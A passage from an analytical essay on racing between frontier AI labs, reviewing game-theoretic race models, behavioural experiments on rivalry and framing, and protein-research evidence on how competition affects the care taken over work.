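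Underrating a rival's precautions can have the same effect as enmity. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams judge each other's precautions correctly. If the laggard instead has no enmity but thinks the leader's precautions work only 60% as well as they really do, it expects 0.6s from staying behind. When the leader is ahead by 0.2, the laggard will overtake if s − 0.2 > 0.6s, so the leader can set s no higher than 0.5 without being overtaken, the same limit as for e = 0.4. A lab full of well-meaning people who underrate their rival can therefore do as much damage as a lab that minds losing. The situation Shaya Zarkesh described at Anthropic carries this danger, because staff there had a motive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI.

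In this model, a culture of hostility matters most when the material stakes are moderate. If the leader has a lead of 0.2 and material stakes alone put e at 0.2, it can be fully safe. Adding 0.2 of hostility halves its safety to 0.5. But if material stakes already put e at 0.8, the same hostility only lowers safety from 0.25 to 0.2. When one lab stands to take nearly everything, the race is already so dangerous that hostility adds little.

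### Racing without ill will

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race between firms that can be dangerous even if the firms don't dislike each other. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which delays AGI but lowers the chance that it causes catastrophe ("doom" in the paper). When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause catastrophe.

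They also find that a firm can expect to gain by achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level, but that firms race even above it. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

An example with invented figures shows how this can be rational. Suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, doom is worth −20 to everyone, and the chance of doom is 60% whoever wins.

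value of winning = 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8

value of losing = 0.4 × 0 − 0.6 × 20 = −12

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its main result on the catastrophe lowering every player's payoff by the same amount, so its size doesn't affect whether a player should wait. If winning and losing the race are both bad but winning is better by 4, it would still be better by 4 if the catastrophe lowered everyone's payoff by 2,000.

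The argument that fear of disaster can't slow a race depends on the risk being the same whoever wins. Suppose a firm can win only by hurrying, which raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 65%. If disaster has a value of −20, winning has an expected value of −9.5 and losing −12, so the firm should still hurry. If disaster has a value of −2,000, winning comes to about −1,297 and losing to −1,200, so the firm should hold back. A developer who says that slowing down is pointless is therefore assuming that the rival would be at least as dangerous, and that assumption could be wrong.

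In the Chicago model, competition doesn't always reduce safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also support enough safety work to make AGI less dangerous if the number of firms is below the critical number. Above that number, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A firm can also improve the outcome by convincingly committing to go slowly, because its competitors then slow down too. This gives some support to the hope for a race to the top. But a commitment is hardly convincing if the lab is free to drop it later, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause on its own under certain conditions.

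Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier found that adding competitors has a quite different effect. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players compete by pushing an unsafe activity further, and all of them are in danger if they cross an unknown threshold. Going from one competitor to two creates the danger, but additional players reduce the recklessness. Because the models' results differ, we should not trust any model very far on whether a sixth frontier lab would make the race worse. Polborn also finds that only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity are stable, even if the others value the prize less. One lab with a strong racing norm could set the pace for several labs without one, like the bitter laggard in Armstrong's model.

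In both Armstrong's model and *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a developer with a lead can give up some of it to improve safety. In the latter, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can raise safety to any desired level, since that developer can be careful and still win. A real lab may not use its lead this way. Neither model includes a racing norm, which could make people embarrassed to ask for extra time even when their lab's lead allows it.

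### Copying whoever wins

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that developers copy whoever seems to be doing well, which is closer to how a culture spreads than the calculation assumed in the previous models. It simulates 100 players who meet in pairs and race through development rounds towards a large prize. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some begin safely and then do whatever their opponent did last. Unsafe players move v times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained.

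When the prize is large and near, the small earnings along the way hardly matter, and the result follows from a few lines of algebra. Call the prize 1. Two safe players expect 1/2 each. Two unsafe players expect (1 − p)v/2 each, because they finish v times as fast but may suffer the setback. Everyone is therefore better off if all play safe whenever

p > 1 − 1/v

But when an unsafe player meets a safe one, it expects (1 − p)v and the safe player gets nothing. Safe play spreads through imitation only if its earnings against both kinds of opponent, 1/2 + 0, exceed those of unsafe play, (1 − p)v + (1 − p)v/2. That requires

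p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them lies what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where everyone would do better with precautions and nearly everyone ends up without them. With more than two teams in each race the zone extends further up, since a larger group is more likely to include somebody who cuts corners and wins. (Below 33%, unsafe play is better for the players as a whole. This comparison leaves out any harm to people outside the race, so it is a poor guide to how much risk society should accept.)

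In this model, haste becomes normal and cautious players keep losing, even though no player is hostile to another. An observer who saw only the later stages might well call that a culture. Incentives and culture are not always competing explanations, because people who never calculate their incentives can still respond to them by following a norm.

Fernández Domingos and Han, who also ran this kind of race as an experiment, added players who start unsafe and then copy their opponent. When selection is strong, the type of player that dominates depends on the maximum risk of a setback. Careless players dominate when that risk is low, players who start unsafe and then copy dominate when it is intermediate, and players who start safe and then copy dominate when it is high. When two copiers who start unsafe meet, both stay unsafe because each keeps copying the other, although either would have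 copied a safe move too.

The length of the race matters as much as its dangers. In one set of runs, the final prize is 10,000 and the market pays 4 per round. At a 60% risk of setback, careless players take over if the race lasts 100 rounds, which makes the prize worth 100 per round. Safe players do better if it lasts a million rounds, because the prize is then worth only 0.01 per round. Developers have to guess how long the race is. Sergey Brin implied that it was short when he told Google's researchers that "the final race to AGI is afoot". If people believe this and are wrong, they will take risks that their real incentives don't justify. Han and colleagues acknowledge that rhetoric about how close AGI is might strongly influence the race, but they leave it out of the model.

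### Trust

AI development may not be a prisoner's dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so," and Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both and presents a model in which such statements can be true. Two firms keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. Each earns more when it is ahead, but further development may cause a disaster that ends both firms' earnings. If the risk is low, each firm wants to continue whatever the other does, but if it is high enough, each wants to stop if the other stops too.

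They then let each firm suspect that the other is "crazy" and will never stop. The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational. With their illustrative numbers and a moderate delay before either firm notices that the other has stopped, the thresholds are about 9% and 17%. Below 9%, even two rational firms keep racing, and disaster is certain. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop at once or race until disaster strikes. Above 17%, they are unlikely to race forever. The payoffs are the same in all three ranges, so the different outcomes come only from what each firm believes about the other.

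The boundaries are so low because, in this example, stopping together is worth about eight times as much as racing forever. Only extreme distrust would make racing the better choice, though different numbers would move the boundaries. Amodei's own explanation was that it is hard to have an "enforceable agreement". Rivals need enforcement when each would keep racing after the other stopped, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If each would prefer to stop once the other did, they mainly need a way to check that the other has stopped.

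In the model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that research. The firms care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only because it ends their profits. The paper mainly studies outcomes in which firms respond to the current state of the race and not to its history. Among these, racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low. When the danger is high, pacing is stable and racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, both are stable.

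In this middle range, identical incentives support both racing and pacing, so incentives alone can't explain which one happens. Each firm has to guess what the other will do, and habits, reputations and public talk of a race all shape that guess. A racing norm could therefore determine the outcome even if everyone in the industry cared only about money.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Their teams choose precautions only once, so they learn only how close the race is, while firms that keep reacting can also catch each other cheating. Labs make new decisions every few weeks, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model seems the better guide. However, *Racing to Ruin* shows that faster detection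 can do harm at middling levels of trust, because it tempts each firm to keep going until it has seen the other stop.

### If safety pays

Armstrong's result depends above all on the assumption that safety always costs speed. We can relax it by saying that a unit of safety slows a team by t instead of 1. To gain 0.2 in speed, the laggard must then give up more safety, and the leader can afford

s = D/(t × e)

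With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, halving the slowdown from safety precautions doubles the level of safety the leader can adopt, from 0.2 to 0.4. Cutting the slowdown to a fifth of its original size allows full safety. Reducing the slowdown therefore helps exactly as much as an equal proportional reduction in enmity, and if precautions cause no slowdown, even labs that loathe each other will take them. If safety makes a lab faster, by bringing in customers or staff, rivals would compete to be the safest.

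The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The incentive therefore probably varies by precaution. A business customer will pay for a model that doesn't delete its files, but wouldn't notice any benefit from two more weeks of testing whether the model could help someone break into a stranger's network.

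In the evolutionary models, customers punish carelessness. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that somebody exposes an unsafe developer, after which nobody adopts its product. This threat deters carelessness well in a long race, where developers depend on sales along the way. It has little effect in a short race, because a developer who is caught loses a share of 4 while competing for a prize worth 100 per round. Market discipline would therefore be weakest among people who think AGI is close, as many at the frontier labs do.

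A regulator doesn't face that limit. Suppose the law in Armstrong's model requires every team to choose a safety level of at least 0.5. The laggard can no longer go below that, so a leader who is 0.2 ahead can choose 0.7 and still win, even with full enmity. Without the law, it could go no higher than 0.2. A minimum standard can therefore raise safety above the minimum, if the regulator can tell whether a lab has met it.

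*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarizes later work by Han's group, in which sanctioning all unsafe developers reduces carelessness in the dilemma zone but also suppresses useful innovation where the danger is low. Sanctioning only developers who had voluntarily promised to be safe avoids suppressing that innovation. Labs already publish such promises in their safety frameworks, though they write the terms themselves and can change them.

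### Incentives or culture?

Incentives alone can explain much of why developers race. Han's dilemma zone and the Chicago economists' race for a prize of negative value both arise without ill will between developers.

Observing that labs hurry more when a competitor gets close isn't enough to show whether culture adds anything, because in Armstrong's model safety falls as the lead shrinks, whatever e is made of. If a leader 0.2 ahead takes half the possible precautions, we can infer that e is 0.4 or something equivalent. But the same behaviour could come from 0.4 of lost revenue, from 0.2 of lost revenue and 0.2 of hostility, or from no enmity and a belief that the rival's precautions work only 60% as well as they really do.

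Telling these explanations apart requires varying something other than the gap between the labs. If money is the cause, a lab should hurry less when a release matters less commercially, even if the same rival is about to win. OpenAI's rush to announce its Olympiad result, when few sales were at stake, is slight evidence against this explanation. If hostility is the cause, a lab should cut more corners against a rival it resents than against another that is just as close and threatens its sales as much. Anthropic, for example, would shorten its testing more for an OpenAI release than for a comparable one from Google. If mistaken beliefs are the cause, good evidence that the rival is careful should slow a lab down even when its revenue and its hostility toward the rival stay the same.

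*Pacing the Frontier* was a weak test of the last idea, because each lab's staff could learn from the signatures what employees at other labs thought, but not what those labs would do. Evidence that a rival had delayed a model to its own disadvantage would provide a much better test.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to measure how much of the pressure for speed comes from impatience for future gains, from each lab's neglect of the risk it imposes on others, and from the contest to be first. Rivalry would most naturally appear in the contest, but so would the ordinary pursuit of profit. Separating those two motives would take information that labs rarely publish, such as how long they planned to test each model, how long they did test it, and which competitor's announcement came in between. Even that might not be enough, because the rival whose success a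 lab's staff most resent is often also the one taking its customers.

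## Experiments on rivalry, framing and risk-taking

To test whether rivalry matters apart from money, experimenters can easily have people make the same decision twice, with the same stakes but a different opponent. Frontier labs never offer such a comparison. However, the participants in these experiments are mostly students or online workers playing for a few dollars, so it is hard to judge whether an engineer would react as they do.

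### A race for two pounds

In July 2026 Fernández Domingos and Han published an experiment based on the race models of Han's group, in which two strangers play a game online. Each player runs a company in a "technological race". In every round, both choose at the same time between Safe development, which takes them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which takes them 1.5 steps. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe earns 2.4 points instead of 1, and against an Unsafe rival it earns 2 points instead of 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who are level share the prize.

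The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything they earned in the race. The risk grows with the share of rounds in which they played Unsafe:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers keep their earnings and can't suffer a setback.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's taste for gambling, measured by a choice among six coin-flip bets, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

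| Maximum risk | Players | From South Africa | Unsafe choices | Average points each if both always play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 69% | 64.0% | 61.2 |
| 60% | 105 | 23% | 55.8% | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 43% | 56.4% | 6.8 |

Two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each on average, whatever the maximum risk. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% cuts the earnings of two reckless players by three quarters, yet people played Unsafe just as often, so they can't have been calculating very closely. This counts a little against the view that incentives explain everything, though it may only show that people don't think hard when the prize is only £2.

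The 10% group played Unsafe more often. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and taste for gambling. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, after players had behaved differently from what their original model predicted, and its members came from different countries. Playing Unsafe was also hardly reckless in this group, because two players who always did so earned slightly more than two who never did.

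The players came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 and used 338 in their main analysis. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Half were women, the average age was 28, and 44% came from South Africa and 11% from Poland. They received £2 for about twenty minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. Nothing suggests that any of them built AI for a living, and the printed instructions mention "technological supremacy" but not AI.

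### Copying a careless rival

With both predictions refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions players made from the second round onwards. Exploratory results like these need more caution than pre-registered ones, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some due to chance.

The clearest pattern was copying. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The regression coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which measures a change in the logarithm of the odds, so to get a ratio of odds we take the exponential:

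odds ratio = e^0.607 ≈ 1.8

Among players who had just played Safe, one who would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe had about a 65% chance after seeing the rival choose it. For players who had just played Unsafe, the estimated odds ratio is 2.7, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

The size of the effect depends on the method. In the pre-registered analysis, which gives every pair of players its own baseline tendency to play Unsafe, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). That is an odds ratio of 1.3, which raises a 50% chance of playing Unsafe only to 57%. This analysis may understate the effect, because early copying between two players can itself raise their baseline. The copying is probably real, but the exact figure is unreliable.

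Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people also often copy their opponent's last move in ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemmas, not only in races. Copying works in both directions, since the same coefficient means that a rival's Safe choice makes Unsafe less likely. An engineer who copies like this would test less after hearing that a competitor had skipped its tests, and more after hearing that it had delayed a launch to finish them. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that competitors will push each other to be safer.

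### Does falling behind make people careless?

The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker than the evidence for copying, although Fernández Domingos and Han put the former in their paper's title. In one version of the regression, players further ahead chose Unsafe less, with a coefficient of −0.296 for each additional step of lead. The p-value is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. In another version, which leaves out what the player did in the first round, the coefficient is −0.238 and is not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

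Both figures also describe only one situation, in which both players have just chosen Safe. If the player's own last choice was Unsafe, we have to add an interaction term of 0.466 (p = 0.011), and the sum is positive:

−0.296 + 0.466 = +0.170

Among these players, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. Adding the remaining interaction terms gives the estimates for all four situations.

| Player's last choice | Rival's last choice | Effect of one more step of lead on the odds of playing Unsafe |
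|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 26% lower |
| Safe | Unsafe | 7% lower |
| Unsafe | Safe | 19% higher |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 23% higher |

Since 58% of all choices were Unsafe, the situation in the top row occurred in a minority of cases. Simpler versions of the regression estimate a single effect of race position for all players. In these, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

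Falling behind could still make people take more risks, even if the data don't show it. People who habitually play Unsafe get ahead by doing so and then keep playing Unsafe, which would link leads with recklessness and could mask the effect. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their estimates are not causal. They also cite earlier experiments on contests in which people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win. The claim in the title may therefore be right, even if this experiment does little to establish it. Giving randomly chosen players a two-step head start would be a much better test.

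Even a clear effect might not be caused by fear of losing. Only the winner can suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose gains 1.4 points a round by playing Unsafe and risks nothing. In the 90% group, losing could even be better than drawing. Two players who always choose Unsafe tie and can expect about 7 points each, but if one of them plays Safe in the first round only, that player loses by half a step and keeps about 17 points. A real lab that lost the race would still be exposed to an AI catastrophe.

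A setback in the game also affected only the player who had chosen to risk it, whereas much of the risk from advanced AI falls on people who have no part in building it. This difference could make real developers more careless, because others would bear most of the harm, or more careful, because many people who would gamble £2 of their own would not risk a stranger's life.

The experiment's main limitation is that every player had a rival. Showing that competition makes people careless would require a comparison group that develops the same technology alone, perhaps against a fixed deadline. Some players surely chose Unsafe just because it paid more in every round, and might have done so without an opponent.

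### Lying to a rival

In *Whatever it takes*, Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016) varied the opponent to test whether people behave worse towards a rival than towards an ordinary competitor when the same amount is at stake. Earlier research that they cite had found that rivalry tends to grow between competitors who are similar, evenly matched and meet repeatedly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind fit that description well.

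In one experiment, 70 students at Ohio State University each advised a student at another university, who in fact did not exist. The other student supposedly had to choose between two options without knowing what they paid. If the adviser told the truth and the other student followed the advice, the adviser would earn 40 cents. A successful lie would earn 80 cents. When the other student supposedly attended the University of Michigan, Ohio State's great rival, 12 of 24 advisers lied. When the university was Berkeley or Virginia, 5 of 41 did. (These counts leave out five students who suspected a trick.)

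The reward for lying was the same in every case, and the difference remained after Kilduff and colleagues adjusted for how much the students disliked the other university and how much they thought was at stake between the two. This is close to the evidence needed to show that rivalry can affect behavior in a way money doesn't explain. The odds of lying were about seven times as high against Michigan, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. With so few students, the data are compatible with anything from about 2 to 25 times.

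A second experiment used 101 online workers. Each played a car dealership owner who was selling used equipment to a competitor and already had a $25,000 offer from another buyer. Some read that they and the competitor had been evenly matched rivals for twenty years, while the others read that the competitor's business was fairly new. In the rivalry group, 56.4% misled the competitor about the existing offer, compared with 32.7% in the other group. But the instructions also told the rivalry group that they felt "a good deal of rivalry" towards the competitor. Telling people how they feel invites them to play the part, so this result is less convincing than the one from Ohio.

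In a third experiment, 243 online workers recalled a real rival, a competitor who was not a rival, or an acquaintance, and then imagined the same negotiation with that person. In the rival group, 46.8% used deception, compared with 24.7% in the competitor group and 19.3% in the acquaintance group. The difference between the competitor and acquaintance groups was not statistically significant. However, on a questionnaire about dubious negotiating tactics, people were more willing to use them against a competitor than against an acquaintance, and most willing against a rival. No money depended on the answers.

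Rivalry barely increased outright lying. In the second experiment, 28.2% of people facing a rival and 24.5% of the others invented a false figure for the existing offer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The increase in deception came from vaguer claims, such as calling a modest offer very generous or hinting at several bidders (28.2% of people facing a rival, against 8.2% of the others). If engineers behave similarly, rivalry would seldom lead them to fake a test result. It would more often lead them to describe an unclear result as reassuring, which is easier to do and harder for a manager to catch.

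People who had recalled a rival reported that their self-worth and status depended more on outdoing that person, and that they cared more about winning than about how they won. This is a plausible explanation of why a rival would bring out dishonesty, but they answered these questions after writing their opening offers. Some of those who had just written something dishonest may have been looking for a reason.

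Kilduff and colleagues also examined 2,788 matches in Serie A, Italy's top football league. Referees showed an average of 6.03 yellow cards and 0.50 red cards when the two teams came from the same city, compared with 4.25 and 0.33 in other matches. The differences persisted after adjustment for crowd size, the teams' league positions and the referee's habits. This suggests that rivalry affects even professionals with a great deal to lose, although referees may punish more readily in a tense local match.

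In the three experiments, the person deceived was the rival. When a lab cuts safety testing short, it gains on its rival but endangers its users and the public. A student willing to cheat someone from Michigan out of 40 cents may be unwilling to put strangers at risk to beat Michigan, and none of these experiments tested that.

### Taking risks against a rival

A safety decision is usually more like a gamble than a lie. To, Kilduff and colleagues (2018) studied gambles in *Going for It on Fourth Down*, starting with data from American professional football. After a touchdown, a team can kick for one extra point or try to carry or pass the ball in for two. In the nine seasons they examined, the kick succeeded 98.6% of the time and the two-point attempt 45.7%. The two-point attempt was therefore riskier, and it also earned slightly less on average (0.91 points, compared with 0.99 for the kick).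 On "fourth down", a team's last try at advancing the ball far enough to keep it, the coach can give up the ball with a kick or gamble on gaining the remaining distance.

After adjusting for the score, the time left, the teams' strength and other factors, To and colleagues estimate that teams tried for two points after 6.67% of touchdowns against historic rivals and 4.86% of touchdowns against others. They tried to convert 12.96% of fourth downs against rivals and 12.10% against others. The first difference is a 37% increase, but it amounts to roughly ten additional attempts in nine seasons, because only about one touchdown in twenty came in a game between historic rivals.

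The relationship also disappears if the analysis does not adjust for differences between teams and between years. To and colleagues argue that some teams are habitually bolder than others and that this masks the effect. They may be right, but the result deserves less confidence than if it appeared without the adjustment.

The researchers recruited students at the University of Arizona who felt strongly both about their own university and about its rival, Arizona State. Such students were common, making up 59% of those screened. Each student came to the laboratory in University of Arizona clothing and spent five minutes writing about the relationship between their university and their opponent's. The opponent, who was secretly working for the researchers, wore a hat from either Arizona State or the University of Colorado, towards which Arizona students feel little rivalry.

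The students then played a card game. Of 32 face-down cards, 30 were worth ten points each and two wiped out all the points from that round. A student could stop turning over cards at any time, and whoever scored more over five rounds won an extra dollar. Among 137 students, those facing the Arizona State hat turned over about 20 cards a round and those facing the Colorado hat about 17, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

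We can work out whether the additional risk was worth taking. A student who plans to turn over k cards keeps the points only if neither of the two bad cards is among them, so:

expected score = 10k × (32 − k)(31 − k) / (32 × 31)

The best plan is to stop after ten or eleven cards, for an expected 47 points. Stopping after 17 gives 36 points and stopping after 20 gives 27. The students were already going much too far against the neutral opponent, and rivalry made them go further. The dollar was the same in both cases, so the prize can't explain the difference. (To and colleagues had rigged the game so that in most rounds the bad cards came very late. Students may have come to think the odds were better than the instructions said, but this would have been equally true in both groups.)

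The students' average heart rate rose from 80 to 88 beats a minute against the rival and from 81 to 84 against the neutral opponent. Students facing the rival also reported thinking more about what they hoped to gain, but no less about what they might lose. To and colleagues conclude that excitement and attention to gains each contributed to the risk-taking. If so, reminding engineers of the dangers might not help much, because they may already know the dangers but care more about winning.

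### What a name can change

Other experiments have tested framing on its own. In the best known, reported in *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), American students and Israeli pilots played a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". The rules and payoffs were identical. According to the *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), a guide for teachers from Mitchell Hamline law school, players were far less likely to cooperate under the Wall Street name, and most finished with fewer points.

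People who tried to predict the players' choices greatly underestimated the effect of the name. A player's reputation as cooperative or competitive did not predict their choices. If the same is true of AI companies, a lab cannot rely on hiring conscientious people while its leaders keep telling them they are in a race.

Calling a game "Wall Street" might make players greedier, or it might make them expect less cooperation from each other. Such expectations could matter because many people are willing to cooperate if they think the other player will. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) tested the two explanations in *Social framing effects*. As in earlier studies, players cooperated more in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game". The difference vanished when only one of the two players controlled their own choice, and also when the players moved one after the other, which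 suggests that the name changed players' expectations rather than what they wanted.

If the name made people greedier, it should have done so in all three versions. But if it worked by changing players' guesses about each other, it would lose its effect when one player has no control or has already moved, because the other has less to guess about. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011), in *Do People Care about Social Context?*, tested the same idea with a game in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Changing the labels did not change how people behaved in that game either.

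Later studies make it harder to predict how a game's name will affect people's behavior. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players contributed significantly more to their group when the researchers called the game the Wall Street game than when they called it the Community game, the reverse of the original finding. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the players' beliefs about each other. This result is evidence against the claim that competitive language always makes people selfish. It fits the explanation that names affect behavior by changing what players expect of each other, since different people may expect different things from a player on "Wall Street".

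*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports on games in which each player can pay into a shared pot. Players' own values and their beliefs about others both predicted how much they paid in, but the framing had no consistent effect.

Race talk might do harm by changing what people want, as in Hagendorff's account, or by changing what each side expects the other to do. These experiments favour the second explanation. An engineer who hears the word "race" every day may still care about safety as much as before, but become more convinced that other labs are cutting corners and that her own two weeks of testing would be wasted.

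If so, race talk should matter less when a lab can see what its competitors are doing. A lab that knew how long its rivals had tested their latest models would not need to infer it from a slogan. But players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment saw every choice their rival made, and they copied Unsafe choices as well as Safe ones. Openness would lead labs to take fewer risks only if it showed that their rivals were being careful.

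The names "Wall Street" and "Community" are much milder than the race language engineers hear at work, and the players encountered the name only briefly. Years of talk about a "final race to AGI" might have a far stronger effect than a game's name. The effect might also be weaker, because engineers already know from years of experience what to expect from their competitors.

### From players to engineers

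None of these experiments tested people who build advanced AI, and none compared people who had heard AI development called a race with people who had not. Any conclusion about engineers therefore depends on how closely their decisions resemble those in the experiments.

To and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only quick decisions in exciting settings, and suggest that rivalry may matter less when people decide in advance or over a longer period. Their own results and those from Serie A fit this. In standard deviations, rivalry had an effect of 0.68 on students turning over cards and 0.91 on the yellow cards that professional players received during matches. Its effect on American football coaches, who plan much of a game beforehand, was about 0.19 for two-point attempts and 0.04 for fourth downs. The comparison is rough, because the measures differ and the students had strong feelings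 about their rival. But the small effects come from the coaches, whose decisions are most like those of an AI lab because they are experienced professionals with advisers and a plan.

An engineer deciding whether to ask for two more weeks of testing can take time to think, and several colleagues will probably look at the same test results. On this evidence, we should expect rivalry to affect her much less than it affected the students in Arizona. The exceptions would be times when a lab behaves more like a football player than a coach, such as the days after a competitor's surprise launch, when managers call emergency meetings and people work through the night. A lab could protect itself by setting the length of testing before it knows what its competitors will release. This is one advantage of a safety framework that sets release conditions in advance, as long as the lab does not rewrite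 it under pressure.

A small effect can still matter if people make the decision often enough or if the harm is large enough. Ten additional two-point attempts harmed no one. But if rivalry led labs to release one more model in a hundred without adequate testing, that effect might be among the more important facts about the industry, even though most years would pass without any visible consequence.

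To and colleagues advise managers who need reliability more than boldness to avoid creating the conditions in which rivalry grows, such as public performance rankings. AI labs have done the opposite, and Arena's ranking combines the similarity, repetition and even matching that encourage rivalry. But the same research suggests that rivalry can be useful where people are too cautious. Earlier studies found that it makes people work harder, and To and colleagues think it may have driven innovation in computer chips. A lab might reasonably want its researchers to feel some rivalry while they look for a better training method but none while they test the result for dangerous capabilities, though it is hard to see how the same people could switch it off.

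The experiments are least useful for understanding a racing norm. Their participants decided alone or against one opponent, and had no colleagues whose respect they might lose by being careful. The Arizona students, for example, could stop after ten cards without anyone calling them timid. Kilduff and colleagues found that people cared more about their status when they faced a rival, but the researchers asked about status relative to the rival, not standing within one's own team.

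An experiment to test all this would not be hard to design. Researchers could show engineers at several labs the same ambiguous test result and ask how many more days of testing they would request. One group would read that a named rival was about to release a comparable model, another that a less resented company was, and a third that no company was. The expected loss of revenue would be the same in the first two groups. Half of each group could also learn that most of their colleagues had asked for more time. The engineers might guess the purpose and answer more cautiously than they would at work. But if they did so equally in every group, the differences between groups would still show how much competition, rivalry and beliefs about what colleagues expect each contribute to the haste.

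## What rivalry did to care in science and engineering

Professionals with months to decide and careers at stake may behave differently from students turning over cards. Outsiders can seldom tell how careful a professional was, but structural biologists publish objective measures of the quality of their work. Investigators also had access to internal records after two engineering disasters, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

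### Measuring care in protein research

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Usually they grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Journals require them to upload the result to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive to test whether competition to publish first makes scientists careless.

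They combined three measures of quality. The first, resolution, is like the sharpness of a photograph. At the best resolutions a biologist can pick out single atoms, and at the worst only the protein's rough outline. For the second, R-free, the biologist fits the model to about 90% of the data and checks it against the rest. A perfect model scores 0 and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63. The third counts implausible angles in the protein's backbone, which are usually mistakes. Scientists can improve their scores by spending more time on the crystal and the model.

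Competition is harder to measure because labs keep their projects secret. Hill and Stein count a race when two teams solve nearly identical proteins and the loser uploads its structure before the winner's becomes public. About 8% of new structures from ordinary labs were in such a race. But a biologist doesn't know whether she is in a race while she is working, and can only guess from how attractive the protein looks. So Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each result, using more than 4,000 characteristics known in advance, such as the species and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They call this prediction the project's potential.

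They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. The promising ones were more likely to be in a race, by 3.8 percentage points on a base of about 6%. Biologists finished them about two and a half months sooner, but the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a project from the middle of the ranking to roughly the bottom quarter. The same researcher also did worse work on her more promising projects, so the drop is only partly explained by careless researchers choosing promising proteins.

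### Scientists with less to gain from being first

The quality gap might arise because important proteins are harder to solve, but adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts difficulty, shrinks it by only about 10%. For a better check, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs, so they have much less to lose if somebody else publishes first. If important proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for both kinds of team.

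Multiplying Hill and Stein's estimates by the gap in potential gives the following comparison.

| Promising proteins compared with unpromising ones | Ordinary labs | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to upload | 2.5 months less | 1.8 months more | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

The structural-genomics groups took longer over important proteins, while ordinary labs rushed them. If the fall in quality at the structural-genomics groups comes entirely from the proteins' difficulty, competition accounts for the remaining 0.39, or about three fifths, of the quality gap in ordinary labs. Hill and Stein consider this estimate conservative because the groups probably care a little about being first too.

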